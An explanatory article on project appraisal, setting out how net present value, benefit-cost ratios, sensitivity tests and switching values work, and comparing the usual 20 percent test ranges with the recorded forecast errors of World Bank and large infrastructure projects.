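# Sensitivity analysis and stress-test ranges in project appraisal: narrow ranges and fat-tailed outcomes

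## How a project appraisal reaches a verdict

Before anyone approves an investment such as a road, dam, hospital or computer system, a project appraisal estimates its costs and returns and judges whether the returns justify the costs. The standard method is cost-benefit analysis, in which analysts put a money value on as many of the effects as they can and compare total costs with total benefits. The idea goes back to the French engineer Jules Dupuit in 1848. A company appraising a project for itself counts only the money it will pay and receive, while a public body also counts effects on everyone else, such as the time drivers save on a new road or the noise its neighbours put up with.

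Governments and development banks require an appraisal before they fund a project. British government departments, and the public bodies attached to them, must follow the UK government's *Green Book* (2026) whenever they propose significant public spending. In the United States, the equivalent rules for federal programmes are in Circular A-94 of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. OMB issued a new version in November 2023, but in April 2025 its director, Russell Vought, revoked most of it and restored the 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025). The restored text, OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), gives net present value as the first of its general principles. OMB (2026) updated the discount rates in one appendix in March 2026, but these rates apply only to lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness studies,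 not to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

The European Investment Bank, the European Union's lending institution, also appraises projects, and describes its methods in *The Economic Appraisal of Investment Projects at the EIB* (2023). About half of its appraisals rest on a calculated rate of return. For the rest, where benefits are hard to price, its staff either look for the cheapest way to reach a fixed target or score the project against several criteria.

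An appraisal starts by comparing the future with the project to the future without it. The UK government requires analysts to keep the no-project option, which it calls "business as usual", on the short list to the end, however weak it looks. The comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose a city opens a new rail line and ridership rises by a third. Some of the extra passengers would have used the old trains anyway as the city grew, so only the rest count as a benefit of the new line.

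For each option on the short list, the analysts then forecast every cost and benefit, year by year, over the life of the asset. In Britain that means 60 years for roads, railways and new buildings. They strip out general inflation, so that a pound in year 40 buys what a pound buys now. These forecasts make up the base case, from which the analysts calculate the appraisal's headline result.

A base case can take a lot of work; the European Investment Bank puts the consultancy work on a large project at five to ten person-years. The people who prepare it may also want the project to go ahead. The bank's staff find some promoters too optimistic about future demand, and suspect that a few are optimistic on purpose, to win public funds over rival claims. In those cases the staff rerun the promoter's model with slower demand growth or a more realistic construction schedule.

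### Discounting and the three measures

The example project is invented, and its amounts could be in millions of pounds or dollars. Its sponsor pays 100 at the start. For the next 25 years, its users receive benefits worth 10 a year more than they would under the no-project option. These benefits total 250, two and a half times the cost.

That sum overstates the case, because it gives a benefit in year 25 the same weight as one next year. People generally prefer to have benefits sooner and to pay costs later, and money spent on this project could have earned a return somewhere else. Analysts allow for this by discounting: they multiply each future amount by a discount factor that shrinks with time. With a discount rate r, the factor for year t is

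1 / (1 + r)^t

and an amount multiplied by its factor is a present value. The UK government sets r at 3.5 percent a year after inflation for the first 30 years and lowers it in two steps after that. At 3.5 percent, £1,000 arriving in year 5 has a present value of £842. For the example project the rate is 4 percent throughout.

| Year | Cost or benefit | Discount factor at 4 percent | Present value |
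|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 1.000 | −100.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.962 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.822 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.676 | 6.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.555 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.456 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 10 | 0.375 | 3.8 |

Adding up all 25 benefits takes one line, because they are equal:

10 × (1 − 1.04^−25) / 0.04 = 10 × 15.62 = 156

So discounting cuts the benefits from 250 to 156, and the project recovers its cost during the fourteenth year instead of after ten years.

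Analysts summarize the result with one or more of three measures. B_t denotes the benefits in year t, C_t the costs in year t, and Σ the sum over all years from 0 to the end of the project's life.

Net present value (NPV) is discounted benefits minus discounted costs:

NPV = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

The benefit-cost ratio (BCR) divides the same two totals:

BCR = [Σ B_t / (1 + r)^t] / [Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t]

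The rate of return is the discount rate at which NPV is zero, that is, the value of r* that solves

Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r*)^t = 0

For the example project, the NPV is 156 − 100 = 56 and the BCR is 156 / 100 = 1.56. The rate of return is 8.8 percent, the discount rate at which the 25 benefits have a present value of 100. A project passes if its NPV is above zero, its BCR is above 1, or its rate of return is above the discount rate used in the appraisal. These three tests are equivalent when the costs come first and the benefits follow, and the example project passes comfortably.

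The discount rate is a policy choice rather than a forecast, and it strongly affects the verdict. The World Bank's handbook *Economic Analysis of Investment Operations* (2001) uses a cut-off rate of 12 percent in an irrigation case. At 12 percent, the example project's benefits are worth only 78 and it fails, even though its forecasts are unchanged.

The BCR also depends on whether analysts count a harm as a cost or as a reduction in benefits. Suppose the project causes noise that does harm with a present value of 20. Counting the noise as a cost gives a BCR of 156 / 120 = 1.30, while subtracting it from benefits gives 136 / 100 = 1.36. The NPV is 36 either way, which is one reason to read the BCR alongside it. The UK government asks analysts to explain the choice when it arises.

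"Forecast" can also mean two different things. An analyst can fill the base case with the most likely value of each input or with its probability-weighted average, and the two can differ widely. In a small World Bank example, a venture's most likely revenue is 20 and its most likely cost is 13, for a gain of 7. But revenue has several possible values below 20 and none above it, so its average is 16. The average cost is 12.4, which makes the average gain 3.6, about half the first figure. The venture also has a 22 percent chance of losing money. Adding up the most likely values can therefore overstate the expected gain even when each one is an honest estimate. Project estimates are often lopsided in the same way, since costs usually have more room to rise than to fall.

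### Pass or fail, and choosing among options

Some appraisals judge whether a project passes a threshold. For example, the European Investment Bank accepts a project on economic grounds if its rate of return is at least the social discount rate, which the bank uses to weigh future effects on society. Other appraisals rank several designs that could meet the same aim to show which is best.

British practice leans heavily towards the second. The UK government tells analysts not to reject a proposal because its BCR falls below some set value, and it accepts that a proposal with a BCR under 1 may be worth doing if it has large benefits that nobody can price. It treats the ranking by NPV or BCR as a first ordering, which decision makers then weigh against risk, effects on the public finances, and who gains and who loses. This is sensible, but the break-even line still matters, because when a project's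 priced benefits fall short of its costs, somebody has to argue that the unpriced ones fill the gap, and a larger gap requires a stronger argument.

Errors affect the two kinds of verdict differently. In the World Bank's irrigation case, a country can build only one of two schemes for a site. The small scheme costs 500 million in local currency and has an NPV of 441 million and a rate of return of 27 percent. The large one costs 2,500 million and has an NPV of 683 million and a rate of return of 16 percent. The handbook recommends the large scheme. Although its rate of return is lower, the extra 2,000 million still earns 14 percent, above the 12 percent cut-off, and the country ends up 242 million better off.

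For simplicity, this example assumes that all the money is spent at the start. The large scheme passes until its cost has risen by about 27 percent, but a much smaller overrun can remove it from the top of the ranking. If both schemes overrun by the same percentage, the small one overtakes it at about 12 percent, because 12 percent of 2,500 is far more than 12 percent of 500. If only the large scheme overruns, 10 percent is enough. Other errors change whether the schemes pass but not how they rank. If each scheme brings in 700 million less in benefits than forecast, both fail, but the large scheme still ranks above the small one. An analyst who has tested only whether a project passes therefore knows little about whether it is the right project, and one who has tested only the ranking knows little about whether the project passes. The British rule that the no-project option must stay on the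 list helps because that option has an NPV of zero by construction, so any project that ranks below it has failed.

### Four kinds of test

Every input to these calculations is uncertain, so the guidelines call for analysts to test how the result changes with the inputs. There are four main ways to do this, and people often use the names loosely.

In a sensitivity test, the analyst changes one or a few inputs and recalculates the NPV. If the example project's cost rises from 100 to 110 and nothing else changes, the NPV drops from 56 to 46. The calculation shows how much the input matters, but not how likely the change is.

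In a scenario, the analyst changes several inputs together to represent one plausible set of events. A regional slump might hold the example project's benefits at 8 a year while a shortage of contractors raises its cost to 120, giving an NPV of 5. The European Investment Bank uses a pessimistic scenario when data are scarce. It bases the values on bad experiences in the same sector and deliberately stops short of the worst possible outcome.

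A risk analysis with probabilities replaces the single value of each uncertain input with a distribution of possible values, and estimates how the inputs move together. In Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input, calculates the NPV, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting spread of NPVs gives the average and the chance of a loss. The two banks disagree about how far to rely on this method. The World Bank presented simulation as the only generally applicable way to overcome the limits of sensitivity tests, and accepted expert judgement as the basis for some of the distributions. The European Investment Bank, writing 22 years later, wants simulation used only where data can support the distributions. Its economists argue that when the distributions are guesses, simulation adds assumptions that decision makers cannot easily see, and presenting a plain scenario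 is more honest. The World Bank's position is reasonable for a kind of project that has been built hundreds of times, but the European Investment Bank's objection is hard to answer for a one-off dam or a first-of-its-kind reactor.

A stress test starts from severe but possible conditions and calculates the project's result under them, with or without a probability attached, whereas a sensitivity test starts at the base case and moves outwards by some amount. The UK government also uses "stress-test" as a verb for ordinary sensitivity analysis, so the word alone does not show which kind of test somebody has done. For both kinds, it warns that the usual ranges often fail to capture rare and extremely costly outcomes. Those ranges include the P90, the value that an outcome is expected not to exceed in 90 percent of cases.

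All four tests depend on how pessimistic the analyst's inputs are. The formulas do not determine this, and analysts often decide it by habit. Development Asia's *Sensitivity and Risk Analysis* (2014), a set of training slides, reviewed appraisals of development projects and found that most sensitivity tests mechanically changed costs and benefits by 10 or 20 percent, or assumed a one-year delay. The example project passes all of those easily. However, completed projects have often missed their forecasts by much more than 20 percent, and a pass means only that the project holds up within the tested range. The remaining question is how far analysts must vary the inputs before a pass can be trusted.

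## Sensitivity tests: usual ranges and switching values

A sensitivity test requires no probabilities and little more than a spreadsheet. In a presentation on the European Commission's appraisal methods, the economist Massimo Florio (2025) observed that analysts often stop at scenarios and sensitivity tests, and that proper risk analysis is regular practice in the United Kingdom but only occasional elsewhere. The width of the tested range therefore often determines how bad an outcome decision makers see before they approve a project.

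### Running the test

The analyst first picks the inputs to vary. The World Bank suggests starting with total costs and total benefits, then single items such as the price of the output, the growth of demand or the price of a major material. Delay needs separate tests, since a project can start late, take too long to build or open on time but see demand build slowly.

Next comes the size of the change. Most analysts use a percentage of the base-case value, but the change can also be an absolute amount, such as a year's delay. They recalculate the NPV, or whichever measure the funder prefers, once for each change and put the results in a table. For the example project, which costs 100 and brings benefits of 10 a year for 25 years, the usual 20 percent tests look like this:

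| Test | Discounted cost | Discounted benefits | NPV | BCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 100 | 156.2 | 56.2 | 1.56 |
| Cost up 20 percent | 120 | 156.2 | 36.2 | 1.30 |
| Benefits down 20 percent | 100 | 125.0 | 25.0 | 1.25 |
| Both together | 120 | 125.0 | 5.0 | 1.04 |

The project passes every test. In the harshest one, the sponsor spends 120 and users receive benefits worth 125.

The World Bank shows a table much like this one as an example of what to avoid. The project in its example has a rate of return of 30 percent, which falls to 22 percent if costs rise by a fifth, to 20 percent if benefits fall by a fifth, and to 16 percent if both happen. A reader of such a table cannot tell whether the risk comes from construction costs, which managers can partly control, or from a world price, which they cannot. The reader also cannot check an analyst's claim that costs and benefits are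 very unlikely to both change by a fifth, because the table does not show what would cause those changes.

Testing only total benefits can also make a project look more robust than it is. Suppose the example project's yearly benefit is the number of users multiplied by the gain per user. If both are 20 percent lower than forecast, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the benefits remain, and their present value is 99.98 against a cost of 100. The project narrowly fails, even with costs unchanged. Cutting total benefits by 20 percent would have given a comfortable BCR of 1.25.

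### The sensitivity indicator and the switching value

Analysts need a common yardstick to compare inputs, because a percent of cost and a percent of traffic growth do different amounts of damage. The sensitivity indicator divides the percentage change in NPV by the percentage change in the input that caused it. With X for the input's base-case value and Δ for a change,

sensitivity indicator = (ΔNPV / NPV) / (ΔX / X)

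When the example project's cost rises by 20 percent, its NPV of 56.2 drops by 20, or 35.6 percent, so the indicator for cost is −35.6 / 20 = −1.78. When benefits fall by 20 percent, the NPV drops by 55.6 percent, so the indicator for benefits is 2.78. A 1 percent fall in benefits therefore lowers the NPV about one and a half times as much as a 1 percent rise in cost.

For any item that the analyst simply adds to or subtracts from the total, the indicator equals the item's present value divided by the NPV, with a minus sign for costs. Here that gives −100 / 56.2 and 156.2 / 56.2, the same two numbers.

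The European Commission's 2014 *Guide to Cost-Benefit Analysis of Investment Projects*, which covers major projects seeking EU regional funds, treats an input as critical if a 1 percent change in its value moves the net present value (NPV) by more than 1 percent. For a simple cost or benefit item, this means that its present value is larger than the NPV. In a project that passes, total benefits always meet this condition, and total costs meet it whenever the benefit-cost ratio is below 2. In a project that only just passes, almost every item is critical.

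The rule therefore separates critical from non-critical variables only among single items, and the result depends on how finely the analyst divides them. Suppose 7 of the example project's annual benefits of 10 are time savings and 3 are avoided accidents. The indicator is 1.95 for time savings and 0.83 for accidents, so only time savings are critical. If the analyst split time savings into commuter, freight and leisure trips in roughly equal parts, none of the three would be critical, even though a fall in traffic would reduce them all.

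The switching value is the value of an input at which the verdict changes. For a pass-or-fail verdict it is the value X* that solves

NPV(X*) = 0

with everything else at its base-case value. If the NPV moves in proportion to the input, the percentage change needed to get there follows from the indicator:

switching change = −1 / sensitivity indicator

The example project's switching change is +56 percent for cost and −36 percent for benefits, so it breaks even if it costs 156 instead of 100 or yields 6.4 a year instead of 10. The switching change for avoided accidents is −120 percent, so the project would pass even if it prevented no accidents.

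Net present value does not change in proportion to some inputs, so the analyst has to search for their switching values. The switching value of the discount rate is the project's internal rate of return, 8.8 percent. If the sponsor pays on time but all the benefits arrive late, the project still breaks even with a delay of just over 11 years. If benefits start at 10 and then shrink every year, the project breaks even when they shrink by a little under 5 percent a year.

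The World Bank prefers switching values to other forms of sensitivity analysis and lists them with the most sensitive input first. In its example, a farming project with irrigation pumps, the switching changes are −25 percent for crop yield, +40 percent for construction costs, −50 percent for the area each pump irrigates, and +60 percent for the exchange rate used to value traded goods. It then judges each change against experience. If poor advice to farmers can easily cut yields by a quarter, the project is risky unless the advice improves. A 40 percent rise in construction costs may be quite unlikely if the engineering is well advanced. A rough estimate of the exchange rate is enough, because even a large error would not change the verdict on the project.

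A switching value can also mark the point at which a project falls in a ranking. The UK government asks analysts to calculate both the value that would make their preferred option's NPV negative and the value that would make another shortlisted option more attractive. The two can differ widely, as they did for the large irrigation scheme in the previous section.

The British guidance also applies the method to benefits that nobody can price. Suppose the example project cost 170 instead of 100, so that its NPV was −13.8. Its unpriced benefits would then need a present value of at least 13.8, or about 0.9 a year, for the project to be worth building. The analyst reports that figure and uses past evidence to explain whether it is believable. Critics can then dispute a specific number instead of a vague appeal to heritage or national pride.

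### How wide the official ranges are

A switching value does not depend on a tested range, but most official guidance also calls for testing over a range, and the advice on its width varies a good deal. The Asian Development Bank's *Guidelines for the Economic Analysis of Projects* (2017) warn against the mechanical changes of 10 to 20 percent that the training slides in the previous section described as the norm.

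The World Bank had made the case against uniform percentages years earlier, using the prices of oranges and urea, a fertilizer. Between 1970 and 1993 the price of oranges averaged 520 dollars a tonne after inflation, and three quarters of the observed prices lay between 450 and 550 dollars, so a 10 percent change either way covers most of them. The price of urea ranged from 70 to 770 dollars, and the same 10 percent covers only a quarter of the observed prices. Over the same years the standard deviation of the price, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average, was 47 percent of the average for coffee and 54 percent for crude oil. A 20 percent test on the oil price therefore reaches less than half of one standard deviation. These are single-year prices, and a project that sells for 25 years gets something closer to an average, so the comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat.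 Some of the gap remains because low prices can last for many years.

Other bodies do specify percentages. Infrastructure Australia, the federal adviser on large projects, lists standard tests in its *Guide to risk and uncertainty analysis* (2021). It raises and lowers capital costs, running costs and benefits by 20 percent each. The simple worst case combines costs up 20 percent with benefits down 20 percent, and a more complex version applies adverse changes to four or five key variables. It also tests discount rates of 4 and 10 percent around a central 7 percent. These are defaults, and Infrastructure Australia also expects tests specific to the project, such as different assumptions about how many people will switch to an improved bus service.

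The central discount rate matters more to the outcome than the 20 percent does. At 4 percent the example project passes the whole Australian set except the run at a 10 percent discount rate, where its BCR is 0.91. At the Australian central rate of 7 percent it looks like this:

| Test | BCR at 4 percent | BCR at 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Cost up 20 percent | 1.30 | 0.97 |
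| Benefits down 20 percent | 1.25 | 0.93 |
| Worst case (both) | 1.04 | 0.78 |
| Best case (cost down, benefits up) | 2.34 | 1.75 |

The forecasts and the 20 percent changes are the same in both columns, but the project passes every adverse test in one and fails every one in the other. Whether a project passes a 20 percent test depends mostly on its margin in the base case, and a low discount rate gives projects with late benefits a wide margin.

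The Australian 20 percent test also depends on the promoter's choice of cost estimate, which may be the average, the P50 (the cost that a project has an even chance of staying under) or the P90. Suppose the example project's 100 is a P50 and its P90 is 130. Adding 20 percent to the P50 gives 120, while adding it to the P90 gives 156, which uses up the project's whole margin. Infrastructure Australia partly deals with this by asking promoters who start from a P50 to run the P90 too, which in this case tests a cost of 130 rather than 120.

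Its guide also reprints ranges for single variables from Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies. Analysts vary traffic that the new road attracts by 50 percent, changes in speed and in crash rates by 25 percent, and the annual traffic growth rate by 2 percentage points. The effect of the growth test compounds. If the forecast is 1 percent a year, traffic after 30 years is 35 percent higher than today. At 3 percent a year it is 143 percent higher, and at −1 percent it is 26 percent lower. In the example project, where benefits are flat, a 2-point cut makes them fall by 2 percent a year and lowers the BCR to 1.29, close to the result of the 20 percent test on benefits.

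The UK government's *Green Book* requires analysts, at a minimum, to carry out sensitivity analysis, calculate switching values for the preferred option, and show both to decision makers. It sets no percentage for the ranges, defining them only as the lowest and highest values that an effect "might reasonably take", and leaves analysts to explain their assumptions. This avoids the problem of applying a fixed percentage to goods such as oranges and urea, but it also gives analysts a good deal of freedom to decide what is reasonable, even when their minister wants the project.

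British transport guidance specifies a range, and a recent correction to it shows how easily a range can be misread. Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026), promoters of transport schemes compare a core forecast with a high and a low scenario. In each scenario, growth in traffic or trips between the base year and the forecast year should differ from growth in the core forecast by at least 50 percent. The earlier wording called for a 50 percent increase or decrease in travel demand itself. The department's *Forthcoming changes* (2026), a notice from April, shows the old and new text side by side and describes the old text as an error.

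The two wordings give very different ranges. Suppose a road has traffic of 100 today and 120 in the core forecast. The corrected rule changes the growth of 20 by 50 percent, to 10 or 30, so the promoter tests traffic of 110 and 130, about 8 percent either side of the core. Under the old wording, the promoter would have tested 60 and 180, and the low case would have meant losing two fifths of present traffic. The corrected rule therefore gives a narrower test of traffic than the ordinary 20 percent change would, at least where the department expects modest growth. A road's benefits may still change by a larger percentage than its traffic, since delays build up quickly once a road is nearly full.

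The Department for Transport calls its 50 percent a minimum, and its own projections suggest that the upper range could be much wider. In its standard scenarios, the fastest growth exceeds the core by 39 percent in 2030 and by 149 percent in 2060. When officials published those scenarios in 2022, the one with the lowest traffic was the one in which people change their travel habits. The pandemic has since reduced travel by less than that scenario implied, and the department doubts that it is still the lowest in models that start from post-pandemic traffic. It therefore now advises promoters to use a weak-economy or low-growth scenario as the lower bound.

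The European Commission's *Economic Appraisal Vademecum 2021-2027*, which covers the funding period after that of the 2014 guide, lightens the rules to reduce the burden on promoters. It accepts several methods besides cost-benefit analysis, including least-cost analysis and scoring against several criteria. A least-cost comparison produces no NPV, so the 1 percent rule cannot be applied, and the only switching value left is the one at which another option becomes cheaper. An analyst can then show that the chosen design is the cheapest under every test without showing that it is worth building.

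### Two inputs at once

The example project's switching values, 56 percent on cost and 36 percent on benefits, each assume that the other input turns out exactly as forecast. To see what happens when both go wrong, picture a graph with the cost overrun c on the horizontal axis and the benefit shortfall b on the vertical axis. The base case sits at the corner where both are zero. The project breaks even wherever discounted benefits equal cost:

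156.2 × (1 − b) = 100 × (1 + c)

This is a straight line from a 36 percent shortfall on the vertical axis to a 56 percent overrun on the horizontal axis. The project passes at points between the line and the origin and fails at points beyond the line. Each percentage point of benefit shortfall reduces the overrun the project can absorb by about 1.6 points.

The project narrowly passes the customary worst case, in which costs are 20 percent higher and benefits 20 percent lower than forecast. With benefits 20 percent lower, it can withstand a cost overrun of up to 25 percent. If costs rise and benefits fall by the same percentage, it fails at 22 percent. That figure is a fairer summary of the project's margin than the separate switching values of 56 percent for costs and 36 percent for benefits, and appraisals could report it with no extra work.

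Adding a third adverse change brings the project even closer to break-even. Suppose cost is 20 percent higher, benefits are 20 percent lower and the benefits also start a year late. If the project still delivers a full 25 years of benefits, their discounted value is 120.2 against a cost of 120. If the appraisal stops at year 25 regardless, the BCR is 0.98 and the project fails. A one-year delay is a standard test, and the project passes it easily when nothing else has gone wrong.

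### What a pass cannot show

A switching value of +56 percent means little until somebody judges how likely such an overrun is. The World Bank says of its own farming project that if a 25 percent drop in yield is highly unlikely, the switching value is useless for practical purposes. This may go too far, because it is useful to know that a danger is remote. But the objection fully applies to the more common mistake, in which an analyst reports that the project can withstand a 56 percent overrun and the reader takes 56 percent to be a lot. It is a lot for the kind of project that usually finishes near its budget, but the calculation does not take the kind of project into account.

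The World Bank's other main concern is inputs that move together. In the farming project, the area that each pump irrigates has a switching change of −50 percent when tested alone, and yield has one of −25 percent. Suppose, however, that a water shortage at the pump reduces both the irrigated area and the yield on that land, so that a 10 percent loss of area brings a 10 percent loss of yield. The loss of area, with an indicator of 2, takes 20 percent off the NPV, and the loss of yield, with an indicator of 4, takes off another 40 percent. The NPV drops by 60 percent in total, and the project breaks even when both inputs have fallen by about 17 percent, a smaller margin than either separate test showed.

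Andrea Saltelli and Paola Annoni turned this worry into a geometrical argument in *How to avoid a perfunctory sensitivity analysis* (2010). If every input is scaled so that its tested range runs from −1 to +1, the possible combinations of two inputs fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of ten fill a ten-dimensional box. An analyst who changes one input at a time moves only along the axes, so every test lies within a distance of 1 from the centre, inside the largest ball that fits in the box. That ball takes up 79 percent of the square and 52 percent of the cube, but only 0.25 percent of the box with ten inputs. Nearly all the combinations, including every one in which several inputs are near their worst values at once, lie outside the ball, where the analyst never tests.

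The argument is geometrically sound, but it matters less for a project appraisal than for a climate or engineering model, where inputs can interact in unforeseen ways. Because an NPV is largely a sum, analysts who know each item's sensitivity indicator can estimate the effect of a combination of changes by multiplying each percentage change by its indicator and adding the results. Only products, such as users times value per user, need a fresh calculation. However, analysts seldom report the effects of combined changes.

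Testing inputs one at a time can miss large combined losses. Suppose a project has ten inputs, each with a sensitivity indicator of 0.5. Worsening any one of them by 20 percent would cut NPV by 10 percent, and none would count as critical under the European rule. Yet if all ten worsen by 20 percent together, the entire NPV is gone. If the inputs were independent and each as likely to err on the good side as on the bad, all ten would err on the bad side in about one project in a thousand. But the errors can be linked, because a recession can cut traffic, fares and land values in the same year, and one optimistic team may have prepared all ten forecasts.

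### Reasons for keeping the range narrow

The usual 20 percent test is defensible partly because it makes proposals comparable. A funder can compare many projects under the same shock, and a fixed rule stops the promoter of a weak project from choosing a gentler test. Infrastructure Australia's combination of standard and project-specific tests keeps these advantages. However, the same percentage shock is not equally likely for every project. A standard design on familiar ground and a tunnel through unknown rock face the same 20 percent test, although the tunnel is far more likely to exceed it.

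Many analysts would also say that they use the range to find out which inputs deserve more work, not to forecast how bad things could get, so its width hardly matters. The indicator for the example project's cost is −1.78 whether the analyst adds 1 percent or 50. The European Commission's 1 percent is not a prediction that costs will stay within 1 percent of the forecast. This defence holds while only analysts use the results, but it weakens once the table goes to a minister or a board as evidence that the project is robust, because calling a project robust is a claim about outcomes and the table only ranks inputs.

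The most substantial argument for a narrow range is that the base case may already allow for the usual errors. The UK government requires analysts to raise costs and lower benefits, in line with the average errors on similar past projects, before they run any test. Suppose the example project's engineers had estimated a cost of 80, and the analysts added 25 percent to reach the base-case figure of 100. The 20 percent test then raises the cost to 120, which is 50 percent above the engineers' estimate, and a much wider test would allow for the same errors twice. Where the base case leaves out even the ordinary allowances, the same reasoning favours a wider test. The European Commission's guide, for example, excludes contingencies from the investment cost when promoters calculate a project's financial return, although EU funds can cover contingencies of up to 10 percent of that cost. Adding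 10 percent to such a base case may only put back money that the promoter already expects to spend.

Even a good correction to the base case addresses only the average error. If similar projects overran by 25 percent on average, some came in on budget and others overran by far more, and raising the base case by 25 percent does not reduce that spread. A 20 percent test around the corrected base case is wide enough only if most projects finish within 20 percent of their corrected forecasts, which can be checked against the records of completed projects.

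## How far outcomes have differed from appraisals

Researchers need records that pair the forecast behind each decision with the outcome to test whether most projects finish within 20 percent of their forecasts. No statistical agency collects such records, so researchers assemble them project by project. They use them to measure the average forecast error, called the bias, and the spread of errors around it, usually as a standard deviation.

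### A thousand World Bank projects

Pohl and Mihaljek, in *Project Evaluation and Uncertainty in Practice* (1992), studied 1,015 projects for which the World Bank issued completion reports between 1974 and 1987. About 40 percent were in agriculture, 30 percent in transport and 20 percent in energy. Bank staff calculated each project's rate of return at appraisal and again when the project began normal operation, usually five to ten years later. The second calculation still relied on forecasts for most of the benefits, but by then the staff knew the construction cost, any delay and the first operating results.

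The average rate of return fell from 22 percent at appraisal to 16 percent at completion. The average was still respectable, but many projects did badly. The bank normally required at least 10 percent, and a quarter of the projects ended below that. About 8 percent had a return of zero or less. The appraised return explained only 19 percent of the variation in the later one, and the line that best fits the data is

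return at completion = 5.88 + 0.44 × return at appraisal

with both returns in percent. On this line, a project appraised at 10 percent comes out at about 10 percent, and one appraised at 30 percent comes out at 19 percent. The most promising projects on paper therefore lost the most.

Pohl and Mihaljek then tried to explain the later returns with facts that nobody knew at appraisal, such as cost overruns, delays, inflation and commodity prices, and with measures of each country's income and economic policies. These additions raised the explained share of the variation in returns to 24 percent at most. Adding each project's sector and region raised it to 31 percent, partly because 61 percent of farming projects in East Africa ended with returns below 10 percent.

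Cost overruns were not the main problem. On average, the projects cost 22 percent more than forecast in current dollars, even though the estimates included contingencies. But prices had risen about 20 percent more than the bank expected, mostly during the 1970s. After removing that inflation, Pohl and Mihaljek found that the average project cost 6 percent less than its estimate. They approximated this figure with price indices because the database held no costs in constant prices. Cancelled parts of projects probably explain some of the savings, and expanded projects some of the largest overruns. Although the average error was small, individual errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 34 percent.

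Real cost overruns also had no systematic effect on returns. An analyst who had tested these projects only by adding 20 percent to the cost would have missed most of what went wrong. Unexpected inflation lowered returns more, perhaps because equipment prices rose faster than the prices of what the projects sold. A 10 percent fall in commodity prices lowered the rate of return by another 0.8 percentage points.

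It would be harder to build such a large sample now. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) found that the share of projects justified by cost-benefit analysis had been falling for decades, and a project's outcome can't be compared with an appraised return if none was calculated.

### Public investments in 104 countries

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021), the largest published comparison, gives a much worse picture of costs. It covers 2,062 public investments of eight types, built between 1927 and 2013. It compares the cost estimated at the decision to build with the final construction cost, adjusted for inflation, and the forecast benefits with those in the first year of operation. It has cost data for 1,603 projects, benefit data for 786, and both for only 327.

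| Type | Projects with cost data | Actual cost / forecast | Projects with benefit data | Actual benefits / forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 1.96 | 84 | 0.89 |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 |
| Power plants | 100 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.94 |
| Buildings | 24 | 1.36 | 20 | 0.99 |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 |
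| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 |
| Average over projects | 1,603 | 1.39 | 786 | 0.94 |
| Average over types | | 1.43 | | 0.83 |

For every project type, costs were on average above forecast and benefits below. The two averages at the bottom differ because roads, which have fairly small errors, make up more than half of the projects with cost data and two thirds of those with benefit data. The average over projects therefore mostly reflects roads, while the average over types gives six bus schemes the same weight as 869 roads.

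Weighted averages and simple means are easy to confuse. Välilä (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, calls 1.43 and 0.83 the weighted averages, but they are the simple means of the eight types. The choice can change whether a project passes. If the example project's forecast cost of 100 and benefits of 156 are multiplied by the weighted averages, 1.39 and 0.94, the cost becomes 139 and the benefits 147, so the project narrowly passes. With 1.43 and 0.83, the cost becomes 143 and the benefits 130, so it fails.

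The paper also has small inconsistencies. The text gives an average overrun of 85 percent for dams, but only the table's figure of 96 percent reproduces the overall averages. The benefit ratios by type give a project average of about 0.92 instead of 0.94. The text gives a typical BCR overestimate of roughly 50 to 200 percent, but the table implies 29 percent (1.24 / 0.96 = 1.29) for roads, the most common type.

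Cost overruns could be harmless if benefits also exceeded forecasts. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45 percent more than estimated, but its benefits were 90 percent above forecast, and it became profitable. A light-rail line from Karlsruhe to Bretten in Germany cost 78 percent more than estimated, and its benefits were 158 percent above forecast. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that higher benefits made up for cost overruns in only a fifth of projects.

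First-year benefits are a rough substitute for benefits over a project's whole life, and for transport projects they are usually measured in passengers or vehicles, not money. Flyvbjerg and Bester defend the measure because projects with a weak first year tend to stay weak. For example, more than five years after the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France opened, it carried 45 percent of the train passengers forecast for the opening year. First-year benefits are a reasonable guide to the direction of the error, but less so to its exact size, since demand for some projects builds slowly.

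### How many projects miss by more than 20 percent

Flyvbjerg and Bester report averages by type, but not the share of projects that fall outside plus or minus 20 percent. Flyvbjerg (2005), in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*, reported that share for traffic in an earlier and smaller sample. He found that 84 percent of rail passenger forecasts and 50 percent of road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent. These figures compare forecasts made at the decision to build with actual traffic in the first full year of operation. They cover 183 road projects but only 25 rail projects.

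Rail lines carried on average 51 percent fewer passengers than forecast, and nine in ten fell short. Road traffic was on average 9.5 percent above forecast, with about as many roads above their forecast as below it. The road forecasts therefore had little bias, but their errors varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44 percent.

A bell curve with the published average and standard deviation gives a rough estimate of the missing shares for costs. The last column of the table below shows the result if the analyst first multiplies every forecast by the average error, as in the previous section. The cost figures are adjusted for inflation.

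| Forecast | Projects | Average error, % | Standard deviation, % | Outside ±20%, estimated | Still outside after correction, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail cost | 58 | +45 | 38 | 79% | 45% |
| Bridge and tunnel cost | 33 | +34 | 62 | 78% | 67% |
| Road cost | 167 | +20 | 30 | 59% | 42% |
| World Bank project cost | 1,015 | −6 | 34 | 56% | 58% |
| Rail passengers | 25 | −51 | 28 | 87% | 73% |
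| Road traffic | 183 | +10 | 44 | 66% | 62% |

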